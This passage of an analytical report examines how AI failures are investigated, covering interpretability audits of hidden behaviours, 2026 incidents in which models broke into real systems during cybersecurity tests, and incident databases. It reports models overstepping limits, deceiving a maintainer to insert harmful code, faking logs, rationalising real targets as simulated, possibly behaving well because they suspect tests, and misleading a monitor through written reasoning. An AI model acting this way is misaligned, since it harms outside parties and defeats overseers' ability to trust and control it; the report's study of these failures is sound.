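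The best way to check whether suspected examples caused a behaviour is to remove them, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is practical for a brief fine-tuning stage, but rarely for the whole of a large model's training. Comparing versions of the model takes less computing. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and used the differences to find the neurons behind behaviours that researchers had trained into it. Such comparisons can show which stage of training introduced a behaviour and what changed in the model, but not which individual examples were responsible.

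### How well the tools find planted causes

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because skilled auditors are scarce and cannot replay a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (2026) replaces the human teams with AI agents and the single model with 56, which have 14 hidden behaviours between them. The agents did best overall with black-box tools, which helped them question the model more systematically. White-box tools helped with some of the models. Agents often failed to use relevant evidence even when a tool had found it.

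These results make it harder to argue that an investigator must look inside the model, at least for behaviours that skilful questioning can reveal. The results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Findings from models trained on made-up documents often failed to carry over to models trained in other ways, and nobody knows which of these models are most like a frontier model that fails.

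Planting a behaviour in a model can go wrong. *AuditBench*'s models may have had other quirks from the start, which makes it harder to judge whether an auditor has succeeded. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. An auditor might therefore have missed a behaviour in some of the other six because the model hardly showed it.

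NLAs have done better in at least one such test, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with NLAs outperformed the others, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. So some white-box tools do meet the requirement of finding planted causes, at least in some cases.

### Causes that nobody planted

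Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this success extends to behaviour that arose naturally. They sampled 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model flag anything unexpected. An AI investigator then ran five to 15 experiments on each oddity, editing the prompt and measuring how the behaviour changed. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator replaced the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", with "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the misleading names were evidently the cause.

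These experiments gave Karvonen and colleagues a large set of known causes that nobody had planted. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Edits counted as true causes if they had shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false ones if they had shifted it by at most 15. In some conditions, Opus could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) up to five times. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result held for two target models and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. It also held after another Claude model spent a night searching for better prompts and settings.

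The researchers had reason to hope for a different result, since Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles and the other three were among the developers of NLAs. They attribute the result to the tools' outputs, which usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. NLA outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Opus had to guess at the connection based on which concepts appeared near each other, and the tools misled it about as much as they helped.

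Internal evidence may still be useful. The test excluded steering and ablation, because a predictor that could intervene would discover the answer directly. It also covered only causes in the prompt, where the transcript already contains most of the clues. Looking inside the model should help more when the model is concealing something, as in the auditing games. But the result is strong evidence against accepting a description of activations as proof of a cause. Each investigation by re-run also cost only about $1 to $2, although re-running a long agent task would cost more. A law meant to find faults in instructions and environments would achieve more by requiring re-runs than by requiring developers to read activations.

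### The dispute over readiness

Some researchers now think that understanding a model's parts is much easier than the field had believed. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest case for this view. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a modern open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen, such as the level below which activity is ignored.

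Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in another Qwen model raised the error in its text predictions by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge could use the description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the alternative was random text, which is easier to rule out than a passage on a similar subject.

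Shone and Dunlap's November study, published by Anthropic, supports part of this. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of a model's layers. Because two groups got similar results with different methods and models, it's reasonable to believe single neurons are often readable.

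Critics question how far this extends. The Goodfire study's figure for sparsity came from only one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed for each piece of text rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An investigator has to trace these neurons, so larger models take more work. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques work on their unpublished designs, but expects at least some of them to transfer.

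Researchers may also understand a model's parts without being able to explain what the whole model did. A 2.9% rise in average error is poor evidence about rare behaviour, which might depend on the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off. And if a model uses many neurons to recall even a simple fact, it probably uses far more to invent a witness. Researchers could clearly label every one of those neurons and still not know how they combined.

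Google DeepMind and Anthropic now put less emphasis on complete explanations and more on practical ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems it can solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within six to 18 months, including monitoring and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

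Lindsey sees a growing need for forensic work, because investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its context drove the decision. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to these questions. This is a good reason to develop interpretability tools, but it doesn't show that the answers they currently give are reliable.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which takes the perspective of insurers, who would have to decide claims on such evidence. They include interpretability in their outline of a proper investigation, but consider it "unlikely to be practically feasible in the near-term" for two reasons. Researchers disagree about how reliable or mature the tools are, and an investigator would need extensive access to the model, which raises concerns about trade secrets and security.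 Access is a serious problem for an insurer or a regulator, but a developer already has its own weights. The doubt about reliability applies to everyone, and the results from Bazzani and Mossing and from Karvonen and colleagues have since strengthened it.

Both sides can be largely right. The optimists have shown that people can interpret many of a model's parts, while the sceptics doubt that anyone can yet use those interpretations to reliably identify the cause of a particular action. A legal duty to explain failures would depend on the ability to identify such causes.

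### What a developer could put in a report

A developer could already report some internal findings as established if it published its checks. For example, it could report that a probe with a known error rate had detected a representation of a test just before the agent submitted the form, or that ablating a specified direction had cut submissions from 24 to six in 200 re-runs, while random edits had made little difference. If it had kept the versions of the model from before and after a round of training, it could also report which features or neurons had changed. These claims are modest, but another team with the same weights and records could check them by repeating the work.

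Developers should present claims about what the model believed or intended during the incident as hypotheses when those claims rest on an NLA's description or a feature's label. Anthropic's view that Claude was only producing example content would still be a hypothesis even if an NLA's description matched it. To support a stronger claim, the company would have to change the corresponding internal state and see whether false tips became rarer. A claim that particular training data produced a tendency is also a hypothesis unless the developer has trained a version of the model without that data. An internal state is only a candidate root cause until the developer has shown that correcting it prevents similar failures in other tasks.

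Nobody can yet give a complete account of the computation behind a long series of actions by a frontier model, so developers could not comply with a law that required one. Developers also cannot yet prove from a model's internals that it had no hidden aim. The tools miss some states, and tests with planted behaviours do not measure how often the tools miss behaviours that arise naturally. An investigator who looks for deception and finds none therefore has only weak evidence that the model was not deceiving anyone.

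## How the incidents of 2026 were investigated

When Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the company was unusually well placed to find out why, because it had the weights, transcripts and training records and had built some of the leading interpretability tools. Even so, it published three different explanations in six weeks. Other investigators had less to work with, and two teams that examined the same incident still disagree about part of the explanation.

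### From a misconfigured test to a fault in the model

The first three break-ins that Anthropic found took place in cybersecurity exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional organisation's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

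Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then gained access to a security company's data. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs. An internal research model gained access to the systems of an organisation unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July, a week after the company began its review. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself does not act as intended. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic said the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of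 the three, stopped once it recognised a real target. Press coverage such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also focused on how laboratories secure their tests.

A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic no longer blamed the incidents only on a failure of operational security. It also blamed two alignment faults. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence that the internet was real in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet determined how far the models had worked out that the internet was real, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs.

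The full assessment followed on 9 September. Anthropic still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but now concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the real internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic also admitted that in July it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed when its only evidence was Claude's own statements.

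The July and September explanations can both be true. Closing the connection would have prevented all of these break-ins, whatever was wrong with the models, and more careful models would have done little harm even with the connection open. The mistake in July was to treat evidence that the open connection was a cause as evidence against a fault in the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still favours the connection as the cause, describing the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than independent model failures. That explains why they all happened in one company's exercises, but not why the models carried on after encountering signs that their targets were real.

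### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, but it missed some transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a third party's system. The model had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

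The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This search was far larger than any outsider could have made, but its reliability is hard to judge. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test, because a search that detected each incident independently with a 50% chance would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how many incidents it might have missed. The search was also aimed at severe cases, and the company discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police only at the end of September.

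### What the re-runs changed

Anthropic examined the three original incidents in depth. Its researchers read the models' written reasoning, interrupted the transcripts to ask follow-up questions, re-ran the models from edited transcripts, and used interpretability tools. They gave the fourth incident only a preliminary assessment.

The strongest evidence of bias in Mythos 5 came from comparing its behaviour during the incident with the judgments of separate copies of the model. When Anthropic showed the copies each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise a real system, but something about the long task stopped it from doing so.

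The researchers next tested whether Mythos 5 would have acted differently if it had recognised that it was on the real internet. They took the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the software and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The share of re-runs in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of the re-runs, roughly as often as without the added evidence. Only an outright statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, and in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

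A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model in 90% of re-runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started on it. Anthropic had not specified in its original prompts which systems were in scope. Judging by the re-runs, a single sentence doing so at the start might not have been enough in a task that lasted many hours.

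The re-runs cast doubt on the most reassuring part of the July account, that the research model backed off after recognising a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs, so the original decision may have been luck rather than good judgement. Anthropic adds that the model might still have stopped eventually if it makes each decision more or less independently.

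Telling the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty had a much larger effect. The test environment had automatically shut down the model's assigned target, and with this change the model always ended the exercise within four turns of losing the target. The lack of an accepted way to give up is therefore a good candidate for a but-for cause. This explanation also fits the fourth incident, in which the model tried to stop but could not.

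By contrast, Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. It acted against the target in about 69% of unmodified re-runs and in about 67% when the researchers added evidence that the business was real. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those actions were limited to reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

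These results would not fit easily into an incident form with one box for the cause. Three models had trouble in similar exercises with the same open connection, but a warning that would have stopped one might have had no effect on another. The results are also limited because another model simulated the websites and systems in the longer re-runs, AI graders classified most of the outcomes, and each re-run began partway through a transcript that might already contain bad behaviour for the model to continue.

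### What the activations added

Anthropic used evidence from inside its models. This evidence came from NLAs, which describe activations in English, and a "template lens", which measures how similar an activation is to those that usually come before a particular word.

NLA descriptions and the template lens both gave faint signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, NLA descriptions suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. The template lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in passages that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched passages. In about 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising.

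Anthropic called these findings inconclusive on their own. It also offered an innocent explanation for the rationalisation signal. The model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool's output, "building a justification for continuing", may only have described the text. The figure of 44 in 234 is also hard to interpret because Anthropic did not report how often NLAs produce the same kind of description when the environment really is simulated.

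Anthropic had a better comparison for the research model. In 210 answers, the model said that it would not act against a real target but carried on anyway, and ten of these answers showed a stable rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the signal also appeared in about 5% of those answers, Anthropic would have needed about 60 of them to be fairly sure of seeing it at least once, but it did not say how many it had. It reported no findings from activations for Opus 4.7.

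All of this evidence came from reading activations. Anthropic did not report changing any of them, so it could not show that these states had contributed to the break-ins. Its two main conclusions did not depend on this evidence. It inferred biased reasoning from the comparisons and the re-runs, and recklessness from what the models did. The activations gave some support to a more tentative suspicion, that Mythos 5 did not entirely believe its own claims about a simulation, and so did its behaviour. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described a question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

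Anthropic said that it trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience of interpreting them. This ranking is surprising, since written reasoning had misled the company in July. It also misled one of the company's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, but about 50% once researchers had removed the reasoning. According to the August post, Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on models' chains of thought in some runs. If it trained any of the models in the incidents this way, their written reasoning would be weaker evidence. The September assessment is more convincing than the July one largely because it compares the reasoning with other evidence instead of taking it at face value.

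### A decision made in training

Anthropic also searched its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. It found mild forms of the behaviour in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models, such as a model deciding that a shortcut was technically within the rules. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding the behaviour. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model correctly concluded that it was in a simulation and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts.

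The most informative discovery concerned Anthropic's decision about which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, only one of which was given exercises designed to teach the model to respect limits, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them. It now says that removing the exercises was a mistake, made on imperfect information, and that it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

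An experiment supports this. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and trained a new branch from it with a wider set of such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the saved version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new branch about 2.8. This is good evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning in simulated tests. It is weaker evidence about the original decision, because the new branch had more exercises than the version Anthropic rejected and the two original versions also differed in how training penalised unnecessary questions.

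To find this, Anthropic needed records of its own decisions, a saved copy of the model from the middle of training, and the computing power to train another branch. It did not need activations. Nobody could have learned this from a transcript, and an outside investigator with only the finished weights would have missed it.

The findings also led to different remedies. The configuration error led to sealed environments and to monitors that block a model when it probes its surroundings or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Because the prompts had been misleading, Anthropic asked its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, and to check that every exercise has a solution. The finding about training led to more training in respecting limits. Anthropic also added pre-release tests for the behaviours it had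 missed. None of these remedies depended on a finding from the activations.

### Two investigations of the same incident

UK AISI had its own incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. This time the internet access was deliberate. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

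The institute reported several mistakes of its own. An error in the task had led some agents to believe, wrongly, that they had to exceed its limits to succeed. The institute had not explicitly forbidden them to use the internet in this way, and had not monitored the exercise as it ran. It had also been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The error in the task does not account for every case, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

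Both investigators had a conflict of interest. Anthropic had trained the model, Mythos 5, and UK AISI, though independent of Anthropic, had designed the test. On 23 October both published studies of the model's part in the incident. Anthropic examined all nine of the model's runs. UK AISI's team, Järviniemi and colleagues, concentrated on the most serious run and then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The two organisations agreed to let a small number of researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts.

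Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full written reasoning, but not detailed information about their training. Their main re-runs used the summaries that an agent writes when a task involves more text than it can handle. They edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person or that the internet was real. With about four statements added, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued in every re-run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 re-runs.

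The team found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them pointed towards a simulation. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, because ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction. Anthropic had seen one of these arguments in its own incident. In both cases, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were artificial.

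However, the re-runs do not show how much the model's misleading summaries contributed to the incident. The original summaries had described real people as "personas" and parts of the environment as simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this wording with neutral language in all their experiments.

None of the main findings in the UK AISI report comes from activations. The report says the investigation relied heavily on written reasoning and answers to questions from the models under investigation, both of which are hard to verify. It nevertheless reached much the same view of Mythos 5 as Anthropic had in September with its interpretability tools. This is further evidence that the main conclusions could be reached without those tools.

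### Are newer models better, or better at spotting a test?

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. In UK AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

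Anthropic's explanation is that its training improved, a hypothesis it had already proposed in September. Its best evidence is the experiment with the extra exercises, in which the researchers changed the training and the behaviour changed with it. UK AISI's results also offer some support. When Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 held back, they mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mainly mentioned practical obstacles.

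Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that suspects such a test may explain its restraint in terms of harm and scope because it expects somebody to read the explanation.

The two explanations could both be true. Anthropic has shown that training can reduce biased reasoning, but not that this explains most of the difference between Mythos 5 and its successors. It did not report whether the branch with extra exercises had also become better at recognising tests. UK AISI has shown only that test recognition could explain the improvement. Its caution seems right for a report that people may use to decide whether a newer model is safe.

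Internal evidence might help answer this question. Anthropic has weakened an earlier model's representation of being tested and measured how much its misbehaviour increased. The same experiment on Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would help to separate the two explanations. UK AISI would need white-box access to run it independently, and its access currently depends on what developers agree to provide. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, in the trade site ITPro), though the institute had tested the model by October.

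The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's September simulation of similar events, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted several kinds of action, including faking an identity, whereas UK AISI counted only attempts to deliver harmful code. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour. A regulator with only one set of results could conclude either that the problem had almost disappeared or that it persisted in about a third of runs.

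UK AISI changed its tests without waiting for an answer. In a summary of the investigation, UK AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised the design of its tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026). It then resumed most of its evaluations.

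| Investigation | Access | Evidence from activations | Causal finding | Stated confidence | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Its own models and transcripts | None reported | Open internet connection and misleading prompt | Current understanding, open to revision | Stop the tests, improve monitoring |
| Anthropic, 9 September | The same, plus training records | Weak; no main conclusion depended on it | Open connection, biased reasoning and recklessness | No single root cause found in training | Blocking monitors, new tests, more alignment training |
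| UK AISI, 4 August | Its own test logs and transcripts | None reported | Persistent agents, faulty tasks, open internet, no explicit limits | Mixed picture on what the agents believed | Restrict internet access, monitor live |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, 23 October | Unredacted transcripts and full written reasoning | None in the main findings | Motivated reasoning; alignment training that may not carry over to long tasks | "Likely" for the reasoning; indirect evidence for training | Count bad behaviour as evidence even if the model mentions a simulation |

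### What the Hugging Face inquiries left open

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and it published a technical report in August. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation, which found the faked activity logs.

But their investigation was limited. Its full title, as cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, describes it as a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. That scope covers what the agents did and how they justified it, but not how OpenAI had trained them. This supports GovAI's complaint that the summer's voluntary inquiries left important questions open. New facts were also still appearing in September, when researchers at Transluce reported early activity by rogue agents, which Järviniemi and colleagues list among the incidents involving OpenAI's models.

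One open question is whether flawed training made the agents willing to attack. Anthropic tried to study this from outside by building a simplified simulation of the breach. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed exercises did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic's earlier post, from August, describes this kind of training as using 80 real training exercises in which models had cheated or could have.

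The experiment makes cheating in training a plausible cause of the breach, but it cannot show that this was the actual cause. It used Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's, and the simulated attack was deliberately easy. Because the public record is not enough to test the explanation properly, an investigator would need OpenAI's training records, earlier versions of the agents' models, and permission to re-run them. OpenAI could run this test itself or give someone else access.

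### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement gives METR "wide-ranging access". Anthropic says this includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that staff may share confidential information with the investigators. In July, Anthropic had also mentioned letting METR sample from the relevant models, which would allow METR to repeat the re-runs.

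With this access, METR can check most of what matters in the September assessment. It can choose its own edits to the transcripts, look for incidents that Anthropic overlooked, and ask staff why they released the version of Mythos 5 without the extra exercises. Anthropic did not mention access to weights or activations when it described the agreement. Unless the agreement includes that access, METR could not check the findings about the model's internals, although the assessment's argument depended little on them.

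The initial agreement ran for eight weeks. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary, but both sides must agree to an extension, so the company could in principle refuse one. Anthropic did not say who would decide what METR could publish. The investigation can be independent only if METR makes that decision.

Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November. The October report by Järviniemi and colleagues on the year's incidents cited METR's work on Hugging Face but no findings from its review of Anthropic. UK AISI was also giving METR transcripts and access for a separate review of AISI's own incident. Before the Anthropic review began, the company found its fourth incident while gathering the transcripts METR would need.

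### Meta and Google

Much less is on record about why models from Meta and Google entered outside systems. For OpenAI's incidents, Järviniemi and colleagues cite a technical report, a page of notices and misalignment reports, and two outside investigations. For Meta, they cite one company post about a third-party test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and for Google, an NBC News story about access to three outside systems.

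The Meta case may share a cause with Anthropic's. An ITPro headline names Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic's explanation also began with a misconfiguration, and its re-runs later showed that this was only part of the cause. An account of the Meta or Google incidents that covered only the test environment would be about as incomplete as Anthropic's account was on 30 July.

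## What incident databases and company post-mortems say about causes

Few AI failures get the scrutiny that the break-ins of 2026 received. The public record is usually a few news stories, an entry in an incident database and perhaps a statement from the company. The databases are good for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they contain very little about why. Companies name causes in their post-mortems, the accounts they publish after a failure. In four prominent cases from 2025, the cause they named was always a recent change, and outsiders could check little of the explanation.

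### How the databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled on aviation's public accident databases. Anyone can submit a news report through its website, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. The database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Each entry includes a description, the date, the alleged developer, deployer and victims, and links to the reports. Editors added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, and incident numbers reached 1618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

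A second collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, also relies on public sources and accepts submissions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) lists the repository's fields, which include the system's name, technology and purpose, its developer and deployer, and the ethical issues, harms, consequences and responses. The study used 1,478 of the repository's entries.

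The largest collection is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software retrieves AI-related events from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The total includes events other than system malfunctions. For example, entries for 10 November include job cuts at the airline Qantas and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

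The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records weaknesses in AI systems, such as a tendency to leak training data, as well as events that harmed someone. Its entries can include test results, which are better evidence than a news story but do not show where a weakness came from. Ezell and colleagues conclude that none of these four projects systematically records what an investigator would need to identify a cause. Because contributions are voluntary, the databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

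### Where a cause might appear

The OECD monitor's entries lack much of the information needed to explain a failure. In November 2026 the monitor recorded that Claude had deleted a year's worth of a law professor's lecture notes and his syllabus during a routine editing task. He later recovered the files. The entry classifies the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the system's task and its level of autonomy, and explains at some length why the event counts as an incident. It calls the deletion a malfunction but gives no other reason for it, and it includes no statement from Anthropic.

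The AIID comes closest to recording causes, because its editors can attach optional classification schemes to an entry. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents one that covers a system's goal, its methods and the technical cause of its failure. Outsiders nearly always know the goal and often know the methods, but they seldom know the exact cause, so experts infer likely causes from the reports and label them "potential". According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the AIID's schemes to the whole database.

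Another scheme, the "causal taxonomy" from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies incidents by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. These labels help researchers sort incidents, but a label such as "AI, unintentional, after deployment" does not explain why an incident happened.

The AIID has also tried to get explanations from the companies. Since 2023, its editors have tagged reports that are official responses from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. A response must acknowledge the incident, and may also explain why the incident happened and what the organisation is doing to prevent a repeat. This tag is the closest the AIID has to a field for the developer's explanation, but it does not require evidence.

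Some newer reporting forms ask about causes directly. Sidhu and colleagues describe a common form, proposed by the OECD, that asks whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. It offers categories such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance, and lets the reporter describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The European Commission's template starts with open questions, such as "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD's form suits a company that has investigated the incident, but someone tracking incidents through news stories cannot fill it in. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, concludes that uncertainty in AI incident reporting is unavoidable, including uncertainty about cause and technical detail.

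### Five responses in 962 incidents

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) tested how much the companies had contributed. They downloaded the AIID in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and closely read the 48 incidents with tagged responses. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five met the database's own definition of a response. Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators, or companies' remarks to journalists.

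The five official responses covered failures such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages within a day of its release, and a security robot that ran into a toddler in a shopping centre. In each case the company could hardly deny what had happened and said it wanted to improve. No company said in its response what it had learnt or would do differently.

The companies sometimes told journalists what had caused a failure, and they usually blamed someone else's conduct. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and had assured it that humans wrote them. After a hospital found that software for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer said that customers could tailor the model themselves. Either statement could be true, but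 each blames something the company would not have to fix, which is a good reason for causal reports to include evidence.

Richards and colleagues also found that an identifiable culprit does not reliably lead to a response. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a tagged response. That larger share is less surprising because the tags on these incidents recorded public outrage, not explanations from the people responsible. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, so the percentages for that group are rough.

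After an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian, a researcher named Macrae used a range of public reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including structural, organisational, technological and cultural ones. Public bodies had investigated the crash and published their reports because it was a transport accident. Most AI incidents have no such report, so a researcher won't find the causes even by reading every available news story.

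### What other studies can and cannot infer

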